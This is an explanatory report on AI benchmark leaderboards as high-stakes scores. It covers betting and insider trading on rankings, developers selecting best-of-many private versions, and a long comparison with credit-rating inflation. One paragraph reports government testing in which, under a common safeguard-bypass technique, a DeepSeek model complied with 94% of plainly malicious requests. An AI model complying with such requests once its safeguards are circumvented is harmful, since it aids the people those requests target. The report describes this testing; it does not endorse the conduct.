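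Sums of this size are too small to change how Google or OpenAI builds a model, but they could tempt an individual to manipulate Arena's ranking, which depends on votes from the public. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) examines how attackers could distort such rankings and how to make that harder. Arena's own decisions can also settle a bet. Under the rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena removes a model tested before release if the developer does not make it available within two weeks of the score, or releases a different version. If Arena removed the leading model on the morning of 31 December, the money would go to people who had bet on another company.

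### Insider trading

Employees of AI developers know things that other bettors do not, such as when a model will come out and how it did in testing. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them.

The technology site The Verge had reported on 5 December that OpenAI was planning to release GPT-5.2 the following week. Although the timing of the bet looks suspicious, anyone who believed that report could have made the same one.

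There is better evidence that at least one OpenAI employee misused inside information. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 *Wired* report that the company fired the employee after an investigation found they had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI did not say what the trades were, so we don't know whether they concerned a leaderboard, a release date or something else.

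The same *Wired* report included an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023. The firm considered account age, trading history and bet size, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Opening a new account and betting heavily might well point to an insider, but a gambler might do the same. In a case outside AI, the *New York Times* had raised questions about a trader's winning bets on Senate elections, but the trader's wider history suggested other explanations, according to Abrams (2026) in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*.

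The most serious case against an employee of an AI developer involves bets on what people were searching for on Google, rather than on AI rankings. Federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, with using unpublished search data to make more than $1 million from these bets on Polymarket, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, as Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports.

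The exchanges have also become stricter. Kalshi suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 of trades on his employer's videos, according to Fortune (2026). Kalshi later began requiring traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work, and set up a whistleblower channel, according to SUN MEDIA's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026), which adds that the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had stepped up its oversight. By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026).

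Disclosing an employer helps only if the exchange knows which employers matter. For a leaderboard contract, those employers include the evaluator and the developers, because both may know a new model's score before the public does.

### First place as publicity

Google and Artificial Analysis both knew Gemini 4 Carbon's score before the public had heard of the model. Artificial Analysis had tested it under the revised Intelligence Index rules of 27 October 2026. Google announced Carbon the next day. Pearl (2026) points out in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that Google said in the second sentence of its announcement that the model ranked first on the index, with a score of 59.

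Within about three hours, the claim had spread to *The Express Tribune*, a Pakistani newspaper, which published a story from the Turkish news agency Anadolu with the rank in its summary line (The Express Tribune's *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026)). Readers who saw only that line would not have known that the lead was one point on an index that was one day old.

Early testing lets a developer see the result before deciding how to advertise it. Carbon was also second on a separate index for coding agents, where Artificial Analysis gave it 59 points and gave 62 to Claude Opus 5.5. Google could choose whichever result was more flattering. Most developers presumably advertise their most flattering results, so the rankings that reach the news are a biased sample of all rankings.

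The value of the publicity is harder to estimate. At first, Google offered Carbon only to selected users, mainly organizations working on cyber defence, and ordinary customers could not get it until 10 November. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, writes that Google had announced the model with "then-industry leading benchmarks", which suggests that it had lost the lead within 13 days. First place may have persuaded some people to wait for Carbon or subscribe to Google's existing products, but no published figures show how many.

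Google announced Carbon about three hours before Alphabet's quarterly earnings call, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% at one point in after-hours trading. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) attributes the fall to weak advertising revenue and to cash flow, which was negative by $9.1 billion for the quarter after heavy capital spending. The shares might have fallen further without the new model, but any help from first place was small compared with the effect of the financial results.

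### Choosing what to buy

A buyer who wants the best-scoring model first has to choose a ranking. Vals AI, a private evaluator focused on professional work such as finance and software, ranked Gemini 4 Argon first of 41 models in early October. The table compares the scores from Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* with the Intelligence Index from later that month.

| Model | Vals Index | Intelligence Index | Cost per Intelligence Index task |
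|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% | 50 | $7.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% | 57 | $6.25 |

Of these three models, Argon ranks first on the Vals AI index and last on the Artificial Analysis index. A buyer following Vals AI would choose Argon, one following Artificial Analysis would choose Opus, and one looking for the cheapest of the three would choose Astra. Artificial Analysis calls its index useful for comparing models, but warns that it "may not apply directly to every use case".

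Some organizations pay for help choosing an AI supplier. In 2025 Artificial Analysis sold subscriptions to AI developers and other large companies, starting at $3,000 a quarter. Vals AI has a section of its site for governments. So there is demand for evaluations, but a company can buy a report and still choose its usual supplier.

The US government runs its own tests. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, opened USAi, a platform where agencies could try models from several developers and compare them before buying. That month the GSA also agreed to prices that didn't depend on scores. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. The developers were presumably giving up revenue to get government workers used to their products.

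The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed worse than American ones and were much less secure. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. CAISI's tests are evidence about the models, but the Commerce Department also promotes American technology abroad.

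Many governments had decided against DeepSeek before CAISI published its results. Texas banned it from state devices in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later, both on security grounds. DeepSeek's high benchmark scores were attracting the most attention at that time, but they did not help it with these buyers. CAISI's results came eight months later, so they could not have caused these bans, although they may have made the bans easier to defend.

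Similarly, in February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The GSA removed Anthropic from USAi. A headline in The Information described OpenAI moving "to Fill the Void". The dispute was about the terms of use, and Anthropic's scores had no bearing on it.

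Private companies seem to give scores more weight. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz interviewed and surveyed technology executives for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. The executives treated public rankings as a first filter, then relied on tests with their own data and on their developers' opinions. A model with poor public scores might therefore never reach a company's own tests. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Arena, so it has some interest in showing that rankings matter, but its finding that buyers look beyond them runs against that interest.

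Another investor, Menlo Ventures, asked 150 technical leaders in 2025 whether they had changed models in the past year. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* reports that 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had made no change and 11% had switched suppliers. Menlo also found that customers cared more about performance than price when choosing a model. It has a financial interest in that finding because it is a major investor in Anthropic, which sells at the expensive end of the market.

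If these answers are typical, a company that takes first place from a rival wins over few of the rival's customers in the short run. A better model may matter more for keeping existing customers, who upgrade without leaving. The survey question does not cover new customers, who have no supplier to stay with.

### Raising money

The clearest examples of scores in fund-raising are in prospectuses, the documents that companies publish before selling shares to the public. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, used benchmark results to describe their models in theirs. Zhipu's prospectus presented GLM-4.5 as third in the world, first in China and first among open-weight models across 12 benchmarks. MiniMax's prospectus cited Artificial Analysis, which had placed the company's M2 model in the top five, and first among open-weight models, soon after its release.

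Zhipu's claim is weaker than MiniMax's. Zhipu chose and averaged the 12 benchmarks itself when it launched GLM-4.5, and a different selection could have changed its rank. MiniMax relied on an outside evaluator's index, although it could still choose which index to quote and when. Directors in Hong Kong can be liable for untrue statements in a prospectus, which should discourage companies from inventing scores but does much less to discourage them from carefully choosing which true scores to report.

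Scores may matter more to investors when there is little else to judge a company by. In 2024 Zhipu had revenue of about 312 million yuan, or $43 million, and lost more than nine times that amount. Investors could not value it on its profits, so a high rank was one of the few signs that it might compete with much larger companies. But the prospectus also covered its customers, research staff and share of the Chinese market, and the investors who bought shares did not say how much each factor affected the price they paid.

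Private fund-raising usually leaves no public document. The AI newsletter AInauten states that Arena's ranking shapes funding decisions, which is plausible because an investor can check a leaderboard in seconds. Proving it would require a deal whose price changed because a rank did, and none is on the public record.

Investors have also put billions of dollars into companies with no evaluation scores, based on the founders' records. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion in April 2025 without having released a model. Three months later Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before releasing a product.

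## What happened when credit ratings gained this power?

Credit rating agencies grade companies and their bonds by how likely the companies are to repay. On the Standard and Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the safest grade and D means the borrower has defaulted. Most grades between AA and CCC can carry a plus or a minus, and investors call each step a notch. Bonds at BBB− or above are "investment grade" and the rest are speculative, or "junk". Many funds and insurers are not allowed to buy junk bonds, so a one-notch downgrade across that line costs a company more than one elsewhere on the scale.

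### Who paid for ratings, and who had to use them

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book that graded most of the listed American railroad bonds. Readers paid for the book, and its grades affected bond prices even though no law referred to them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that public information largely explained Moody's grades, yet yields still rose on bonds that he graded lower than their market prices implied.

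The agencies kept selling ratings to subscribers for about sixty years. They did poorly for much of that time because they had failed to foresee the fall in bond prices that began in late 1929, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report. Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) repeats a common explanation, that cheap photocopying let subscribers pass ratings on to people who had not paid. Under the new model, called issuer-pays, anyone could read a rating for free. In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the value of most deals, with a minimum of $67,500. At that rate, the fee on a $500 million bond was $212,500.

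American regulators had used ratings since the 1930s to restrict which bonds banks could hold. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote them into its capital rules for brokers, who could set aside less money against bonds rated highly by an agency the SEC recognized. Rules for insurers, pension funds and money market funds also came to rely on ratings. Even an investor who didn't believe a downgrade might now sell the bond because holding it had become more expensive or illegal. As Bernstein and colleagues point out, this makes it impossible to tell from modern ratings alone how much of their effect comes from the information in them.

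In two episodes, bond prices moved when the grading changed, even though the borrowers had not. In April 1982 Moody's gave investors finer information by splitting its grades, so that a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Bond yields moved in the direction of the new labels, according to research summarized in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011). In 2005 the bank Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indexes calculated a company's rating when the agencies disagreed. It had used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings, but it added a smaller agency, Fitch, and began using the middle of the three. Some junk bonds became investment grade in the index and their prices rose, although no agency had changed its opinion.

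### Companies that aim at a grade

Kisgen (2006), in *Credit Ratings and Capital Structure*, studied whether American companies change their borrowing to protect or improve a rating. Using data from 1986 to 2001, Kisgen found that companies close to moving up or down a letter grade, such as those rated A+ or A−, issued less debt relative to equity than other companies. Lenders may be wary of companies near a downgrade, which could explain why those companies issued less debt, but not why companies near an upgrade did too.

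Borrowing less made companies near a boundary between grades less likely to default, so it improved what the rating measures as well as the rating itself. The distortion was that companies in the middle of a grade, which had much the same financial reasons for caution, limited their borrowing less because they weren't close to a boundary.

Kisgen's later work studies a case closer to a change in the rules of an AI index. Moody's adjusts a company's reported debt before deciding on a rating, and in 2006 it revised several of these adjustments. *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings* (Kisgen, 2018) found that companies then changed their borrowing and investment in 2007. In the study overall, the adjustments mattered most to companies near the investment-grade line and to those whose bond contracts had terms tied to ratings.

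Researchers disagree about how much credit ratings affect companies' borrowing in general. In a 2001 survey, finance executives ranked keeping their credit rating second among their aims when deciding how much to borrow. But Kemper and Rao (2013) conclude in *Do Credit Ratings Really Affect Capital Structure?* that ratings are not a first-order concern in these decisions. These findings can both be true if ratings matter a lot to companies one notch above junk and very little to most others.

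A bank putting together a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) can design it around the grade, while a company can only adjust a business that already exists. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds whose income goes to several classes of investors, called tranches, in a fixed order. The bottom tranche takes the first losses. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans, and an agency calculates that the chance of losing more than $30 million is low enough to meet its AAA standard. The top $70 million can then be rated AAA, even if none of the loans would earn that grade alone. If the bank swaps in loans that count as slightly safer under the agency's formula, perhaps $75 million will qualify. AAA investors accept lower interest, so the bank wants that tranche to be as large as possible.

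*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that banks had free access to the rating agencies' software and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. The sale documents typically made a minimum rating a condition of the deal. If a bank couldn't get the rating it wanted, it had to change the deal's structure, for instance by resizing the tranches.

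Building a product that only just meets a standard is fine if the standard is sound, but the agencies' formulas had errors. A bank that searches for the cheapest pool that passes tends to pick the loans whose risk the formula most underestimates. A formula with a small average error can therefore have a large error on the products that banks actually build. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) found that securities backed by home equity loans or first mortgages accounted for 64% of the downgrades of structured products in 2007 and 2008. CDOs built from asset-backed securities accounted for 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide.

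### Agencies and the companies that pay them

S&P began charging issuers four years after Moody's did, which gave researchers an unusually good way to test whether these fees affected ratings. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) looked at corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 that both agencies had rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A recession or a boom would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it could not easily explain why the gap closed.

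The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered a bond's yield by roughly 10 basis points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. Jiang and colleagues report in the published version that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. An agency has most to gain from pleasing the issuer when fees are higher, and an issuer has most to gain from a better rating when credit quality is lower.

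Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, though, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies adopted issuer-pays, they predicted default more accurately and promptly relative to agencies paid by investors. This may be because companies also show private information to the agencies they pay. That could also explain why weaker companies gained most, since their public accounts leave more room for doubt. The switch probably made ratings more favourable, but the evidence that it made them less useful is mixed.

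Charging investors does not remove the pressure either. Egan-Jones sells its ratings to investors, and *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the agency tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer that wants a high yield but must hold more capital against low-rated bonds has reason to prefer a generous agency.

Becker and Milbourn studied how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch became a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn compared the two older agencies' ratings across industries and years from 1995 to 2006, and tested the quality of those ratings in three ways.

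Ratings were higher when Fitch had a larger market share. When its share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), company ratings averaged 0.19 notches higher, as if one company in five had gained a notch. The effect fell to about one company in nine after adjusting for each company's finances and fixed traits, and for individual bonds, it was one bond in 17.

Ratings also became less informative. The relationship between a bond's rating and its yield was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large share (the 75th percentile) than where it had a small one (the 25th). In one version of the default test, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

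Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch expanded, which suggests that default was not inherently harder to predict there. Fitch's share was also unrelated to how fast an industry was borrowing or how profitable it was. Becker and Milbourn concede that they cannot conclusively rule out some other cause. The effect of competition also seems to depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did.

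Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition gives an agency less reason to protect its reputation, because it has less future profit to lose. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $5 million by inflating some ratings, but has a 10% chance of being caught and losing all its future profits. If those profits are worth $80 million, the expected loss is $8 million, which is more than the agency would gain. If a new rival halves those profits to $40 million, the expected loss falls to $4 million, and inflating ratings becomes profitable. Many regulators had expected competition to have the opposite effect.

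Agencies departed furthest from their own standards when rating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each deal that the agency's computer model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. The correlation between the two was only 0.49. In about 84% of the deals where they differed, the agency rated a larger share AAA than the model would have, and the average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points of the deal.

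| CDOs, by share graded AAA in the agency's model | AAA share in the model | Adjustment | AAA share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

Griffin and Tang found that the analysts' adjustments to the computer model's results were not explained by the manager's experience or by protections such as insurance, which could have been good reasons to overrule the model. The deals with the largest adjustments also had more downgrades by July 2009, which makes it less likely that the analysts had spotted strengths the model missed.

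The agency was also lenient in applying its published AAA standard for default risk. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met that standard, and most of the others met only the AA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that without either kind of leniency, the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

According to a research summary from the Review of Finance, the agencies earned 2.5 times as much from rating structured products as from rating corporate bonds in 2005, and they gave their most generous ratings to the types of debt that earned them the most.

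### Ratings shopping

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest, by asking several agencies for an opinion and publishing only the most favourable. This is known as ratings shopping. Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, said that a bank that disagreed with Moody's could "try its luck with a competitor like S&P" (quoted in Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008).

Suppose each agency's estimate of a bond's quality is right on average, but has a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of two estimates is too high by 0.56σ on average, and the best of three by 0.85σ. On a 100-point quality scale, the average inflation would be:

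| | One agency | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bond (σ = 1) | 0 | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Complex product (σ = 10) | 0 | 5.6 points | 8.5 points |

Shopping for ratings is only worthwhile if the agencies disagree, which is more likely when the products are complex. Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, use this to explain the timing of ratings inflation. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so Skreta and Veldkamp looked for a more recent change and proposed the growing complexity of the products. In their model, extra competition makes the bias worse because issuers have more opinions to choose from. Having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but investors might then buy too few ratings to keep the market going.

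Investors who knew that an issuer had picked the better of two ratings on a complex product could subtract 5.6 points and lose nothing. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) therefore assumes that some investors take ratings at face value, and that agencies can understate risk to win business. An agency has more to gain from inflating a rating when more investors will believe it, and less to lose when a damaged reputation would cost it little business. Bolton and colleagues argue that more investors are trusting during booms, so ratings would be most inflated when people are least worried about it. Two competing agencies can even serve investors worse than a monopoly, because issuers can shop between them for the better rating.

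Corporate bond issuers had little room to shop for ratings. Moody's and S&P had a policy of rating almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not hide a bad opinion by declining to buy it. CDO issuers could hide one this way, because an agency needed private information about the pool to rate it.

But shopping doesn't fully explain the CDO ratings either. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping were the only cause, the opposite should have been true, since a second agency might have refused to give the single-rated tranches AAA. The agencies also tended to adjust their results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They seem to have been matching each other's leniency, so a second rating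 gave investors less protection than they thought.

### Ratings that cause what they predict

Rating triggers are contract terms that require a company to pay more interest, repay a loan early or hand over cash as security if its rating falls below a stated level. They protect lenders individually, but they all take effect when the company is least able to pay. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of companies reported having rating triggers.

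Agencies struggled with how to rate companies with rating triggers. In December 2001, after the energy company Enron collapsed, S&P explained that it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But ignoring triggers means that two companies can get the same rating even though a downgrade would put one in much more danger. By 2004 S&P had partly changed this policy.

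The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on CDOs under contracts that could require it to post more collateral if its credit rating fell. When it lost its AAA rating in 2005, it had to post $1.16 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit rating woes sent AIG spiraling*. By August 2008 it had posted $16.5 billion, and it warned in its quarterly report that it could be asked for up to $13.3 billion more if S&P cut its rating to A+ and Moody's cut it to the equivalent grade, A1. ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reproduces the passage.

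S&P cut AIG's rating on 15 September 2008, citing "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs" and growing mortgage losses. The downgrade itself left AIG needing another $14.5 billion in collateral, according to ProPublica's timeline of the collapse. The next day, the Federal Reserve committed $85 billion, and the government took rights to 79.9% of the company.

The downgrade determined when AIG ran out of cash, but it was far from the only cause, and a healthy company could have survived the same triggers. In *AIG in Hindsight*, McDonald and Paulson (2015) describe two large bets on real estate. In one, which was unrelated to the CDO contracts, AIG lent out securities that belonged to its insurance companies, invested the proceeds in mortgage products and lost at least $21 billion.

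In Manso's model, a credit rating can be accurate and still do harm. The agency wants only to match each grade to the right chance of default, and a company's owners stop paying its debts once the business is no longer worth saving. A lower rating raises the interest the company pays, so its owners give up sooner, which makes the lower rating correct.

A simplified example shows how two different ratings of the same company can both be right. A company owes $100 million. Its earnings before interest next year are equally likely to fall anywhere between $4 million and $54 million, and the company defaults if those earnings don't cover its interest. A rating agency gives a high rating if the chance of default is below 5%. Lenders charge the company 5% interest if its rating is high and 12% if it is low.

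| Rating | Interest due | Chance of default | Is the rating accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $5 million | (5 − 4) / 50 = 2% | Yes, below 5% |
| Low | $12 million | (12 − 4) / 50 = 16% | Yes, above 5% |

Both rows describe the same company, and counting defaults later would not show that the agency had made a mistake in either case.

Now suppose bad news lowers the whole range of earnings by $2 million. Even at the lower interest rate, the chance of default is now (5 − 2) / 50, or 6%, so the high rating is no longer accurate. The agency downgrades the company, its interest bill rises to $12 million, and the chance of default becomes (12 − 2) / 50, or 20%. The bad news accounts for 4 points of the increase and the downgrade for the other 14, an effect investors call a credit cliff.

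Manso's model can have two stable outcomes, but it has only one if the interest rate is fixed or if earnings follow a common mathematical pattern in which shocks are permanent. In an example where earnings tend to return to normal, expected bankruptcy losses were close to zero in the lenient outcome and about 10% of the company's value in the harsh one.

Manso draws from this the unfashionable conclusion that the issuer-pays model can do some good, because an agency that collects a small fee for as long as the company survives has a reason to prefer the lenient outcome. The argument requires the fee to matter much less to the agency than its reputation. That is a reasonable assumption for one corporate bond among thousands, but a poor one for the CDO market, where a few large banks brought much of the business.

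Some experimental evidence supports the benefits of lenient ratings. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, in *Credit ratings and investments*, compared experimental markets with and without a rating agency. When funding affected a company's prospects, ratings worked mainly by changing what investors expected others to do, and inflated ratings tended to improve the outcome by getting people to invest together.

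### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Investors can eventually check an agency's ratings against defaults. If AA bonds default as often as BB bonds, the grades were wrong. AI scores have no equivalent check. A customer may find that a model with 59 points on the Intelligence Index is bad at her work, but that doesn't prove the score was wrong, and nobody compiles such cases into a record like the one kept for defaults. An inflated AI score could therefore last longer than an inflated credit rating.

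However, this check is very slow for credit ratings. Many corporate bonds mature ten or twenty years after agencies first rate them, and few borrowers default in good times, so generous and careful ratings look much the same then. The agency in Griffin and Tang's data departed from its own AAA standard for a decade before the losses came.

AI scores can be checked sooner than credit ratings, because anyone with access to a released model can test it again. A full run of the Intelligence Index can cost less than $3,000, while checking a credit rating can mean waiting years to see whether the borrower defaults. Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's consent, just as Moody's and S&P would rate a corporate bond whether or not the issuer wanted them to. An unreleased model is more like a CDO, because the developer decides who may test it. The developer can also try several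 private versions and publish only the best result, which is a form of ratings shopping.

Retesting can't show that the test measures what buyers need, even with new questions. Stricter testing also doesn't always discourage cheating. In a theoretical model from *Credit Ratings* (Cohn, Rajan and Strobl, 2013), issuers sometimes manipulate their information more when screening is more intense, because passing a strict check is worth more than passing a lax one.

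Another large difference is that few laws yet depend on AI scores, so no pension fund has to sell anything because a model drops to eighth place. Evaluators therefore face less of the pressure that Fazeli found at Egan-Jones. But Moody's 1909 book moved bond yields even though it had no legal force either.

AIG's collapse is the part of the credit rating story that applies least to AI evaluations. A developer whose model falls in the rankings might find it harder to fund its next model, in a slow version of Manso's loop, but the developer would have months to respond. The best-documented contracts that pay out on an AI ranking are bets between traders, which don't require the developer to pay anyone.

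## How do AI developers respond to being scored?

A developer that wants a higher score can build a better model, or it can do work that helps only on the test. Most developers probably do both. How they divide their effort depends on which is easier and on how much an extra point is worth to them.

### Real ability and test-specific work

Suppose a developer puts a units of work into a model's real ability and b units into work that helps only on the test, such as practising its question format. The score is a + kb. If k is 1.5, a unit of test-specific work adds 1.5 points, while a unit of work on real ability adds one. If the developer earns p per point, its income is p(a + kb).

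Suppose different teams do the real work and the test-specific work, at costs of a²/2 and b²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The next unit of real work costs a and earns p, so the developer stops at a = p. Likewise, it stops test-specific work at b = kp, so higher stakes increase both kinds of work.

Now suppose the same engineers and computers have to do both kinds of work, at a total cost of (a + b)²/2. An extra unit of either kind costs the same, so the developer does only the kind that earns more. If k is above 1, that is the test-specific work, and the developer does no work on ability.

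This is too pessimistic, because customers can partly judge a model for themselves. Suppose they pay an extra 3 for each unit of ability, whatever the score. Work on ability then earns p + 3 per unit and test-specific work earns 1.5p, so the developer works only on ability when p is below 6 and only on the test when it is above 6.

| Case (k = 1.5) | Value of a point (p) | Real ability (a) | Test-specific work (b) | Score |
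|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate costs | 4 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| | 8 | 8 | 12 | 26 |
| Shared effort | 4 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| | 8 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Shared effort, and customers also pay for ability | 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| | 8 | 0 | 12 | 18 |

In the last case, doubling the stakes raises the score from 7 to 18 and cuts real ability from 7 to 0. An actual developer would shift its effort gradually, but in the same direction.

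The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect what isn't tested. They showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage than by rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure.

An evaluator can partly control k. Test-specific work helps less when developers have never seen the questions, and more when they can submit many versions of a model and keep the best score.

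### Private testing at Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used Arena's ranking between January 2024 and April 2025. The data covered 243 models from 42 developers and about 2 million battles, Arena's term for head-to-head votes. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and the study began after they noticed that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. They therefore had an interest in the result, but also had data that outsiders lacked, including the questions Arena had sent to Cohere's models.

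Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names such as "goblin" and "deep-inertia". To count these models, the researchers ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. In the main ranking, they found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon, 2 from OpenAI and 1 from xAI. Meta had 16 more in a separate ranking for models that can interpret images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

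The counts are approximate, because a model may misidentify its maker and 14 private models could not be matched to any developer. They also cover a period just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, when Meta may have been testing more heavily than usual.

Developers could see each private model's score without publishing it. The researchers suspect that some developers had been choosing among several versions for a while. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Google model took first place on the 21st. A week is too short to build a new model, so Google had probably been testing more than one.

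### How much does it help to pick the best of many?

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, as ratings shopping does. If models are equally good and their measured ratings differ only by chance, following a bell curve, the highest of ten ratings will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 27 will be about 2.0 above it.

Singh and colleagues calculate that for evenly matched models, the standard deviation of a model's score is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. A developer that entered ten identical copies of a model and published the best score would gain, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations from luck alone, or 10 points if each copy received 3,000 votes.

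But developers enter versions that they have trained differently, so some really are better than others. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative figure from the paper. Adding the noise raises the standard deviation of the scores to √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points. The highest scorer of ten will then be 32 points above the average. On average, 20²/21², or 91%, of that lead is real and the rest is luck.

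| Versions tested | Identical: gain from luck | Different: total gain | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 43 | 4 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain from ten versions at about 100 points in one of its summaries, but its main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. It would require the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of 65 points, which is a lot for versions of the same model.

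The researchers also tried the strategy on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce that 17-point gap. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. If the margins are 95% intervals, this 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. The experiment shows that the strategy can work, but one pair of each kind is too few to estimate how much a developer would usually gain.

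### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of the study. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and adds that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the study's simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that the size of the simulated gain depended entirely on the assumed size of those differences.

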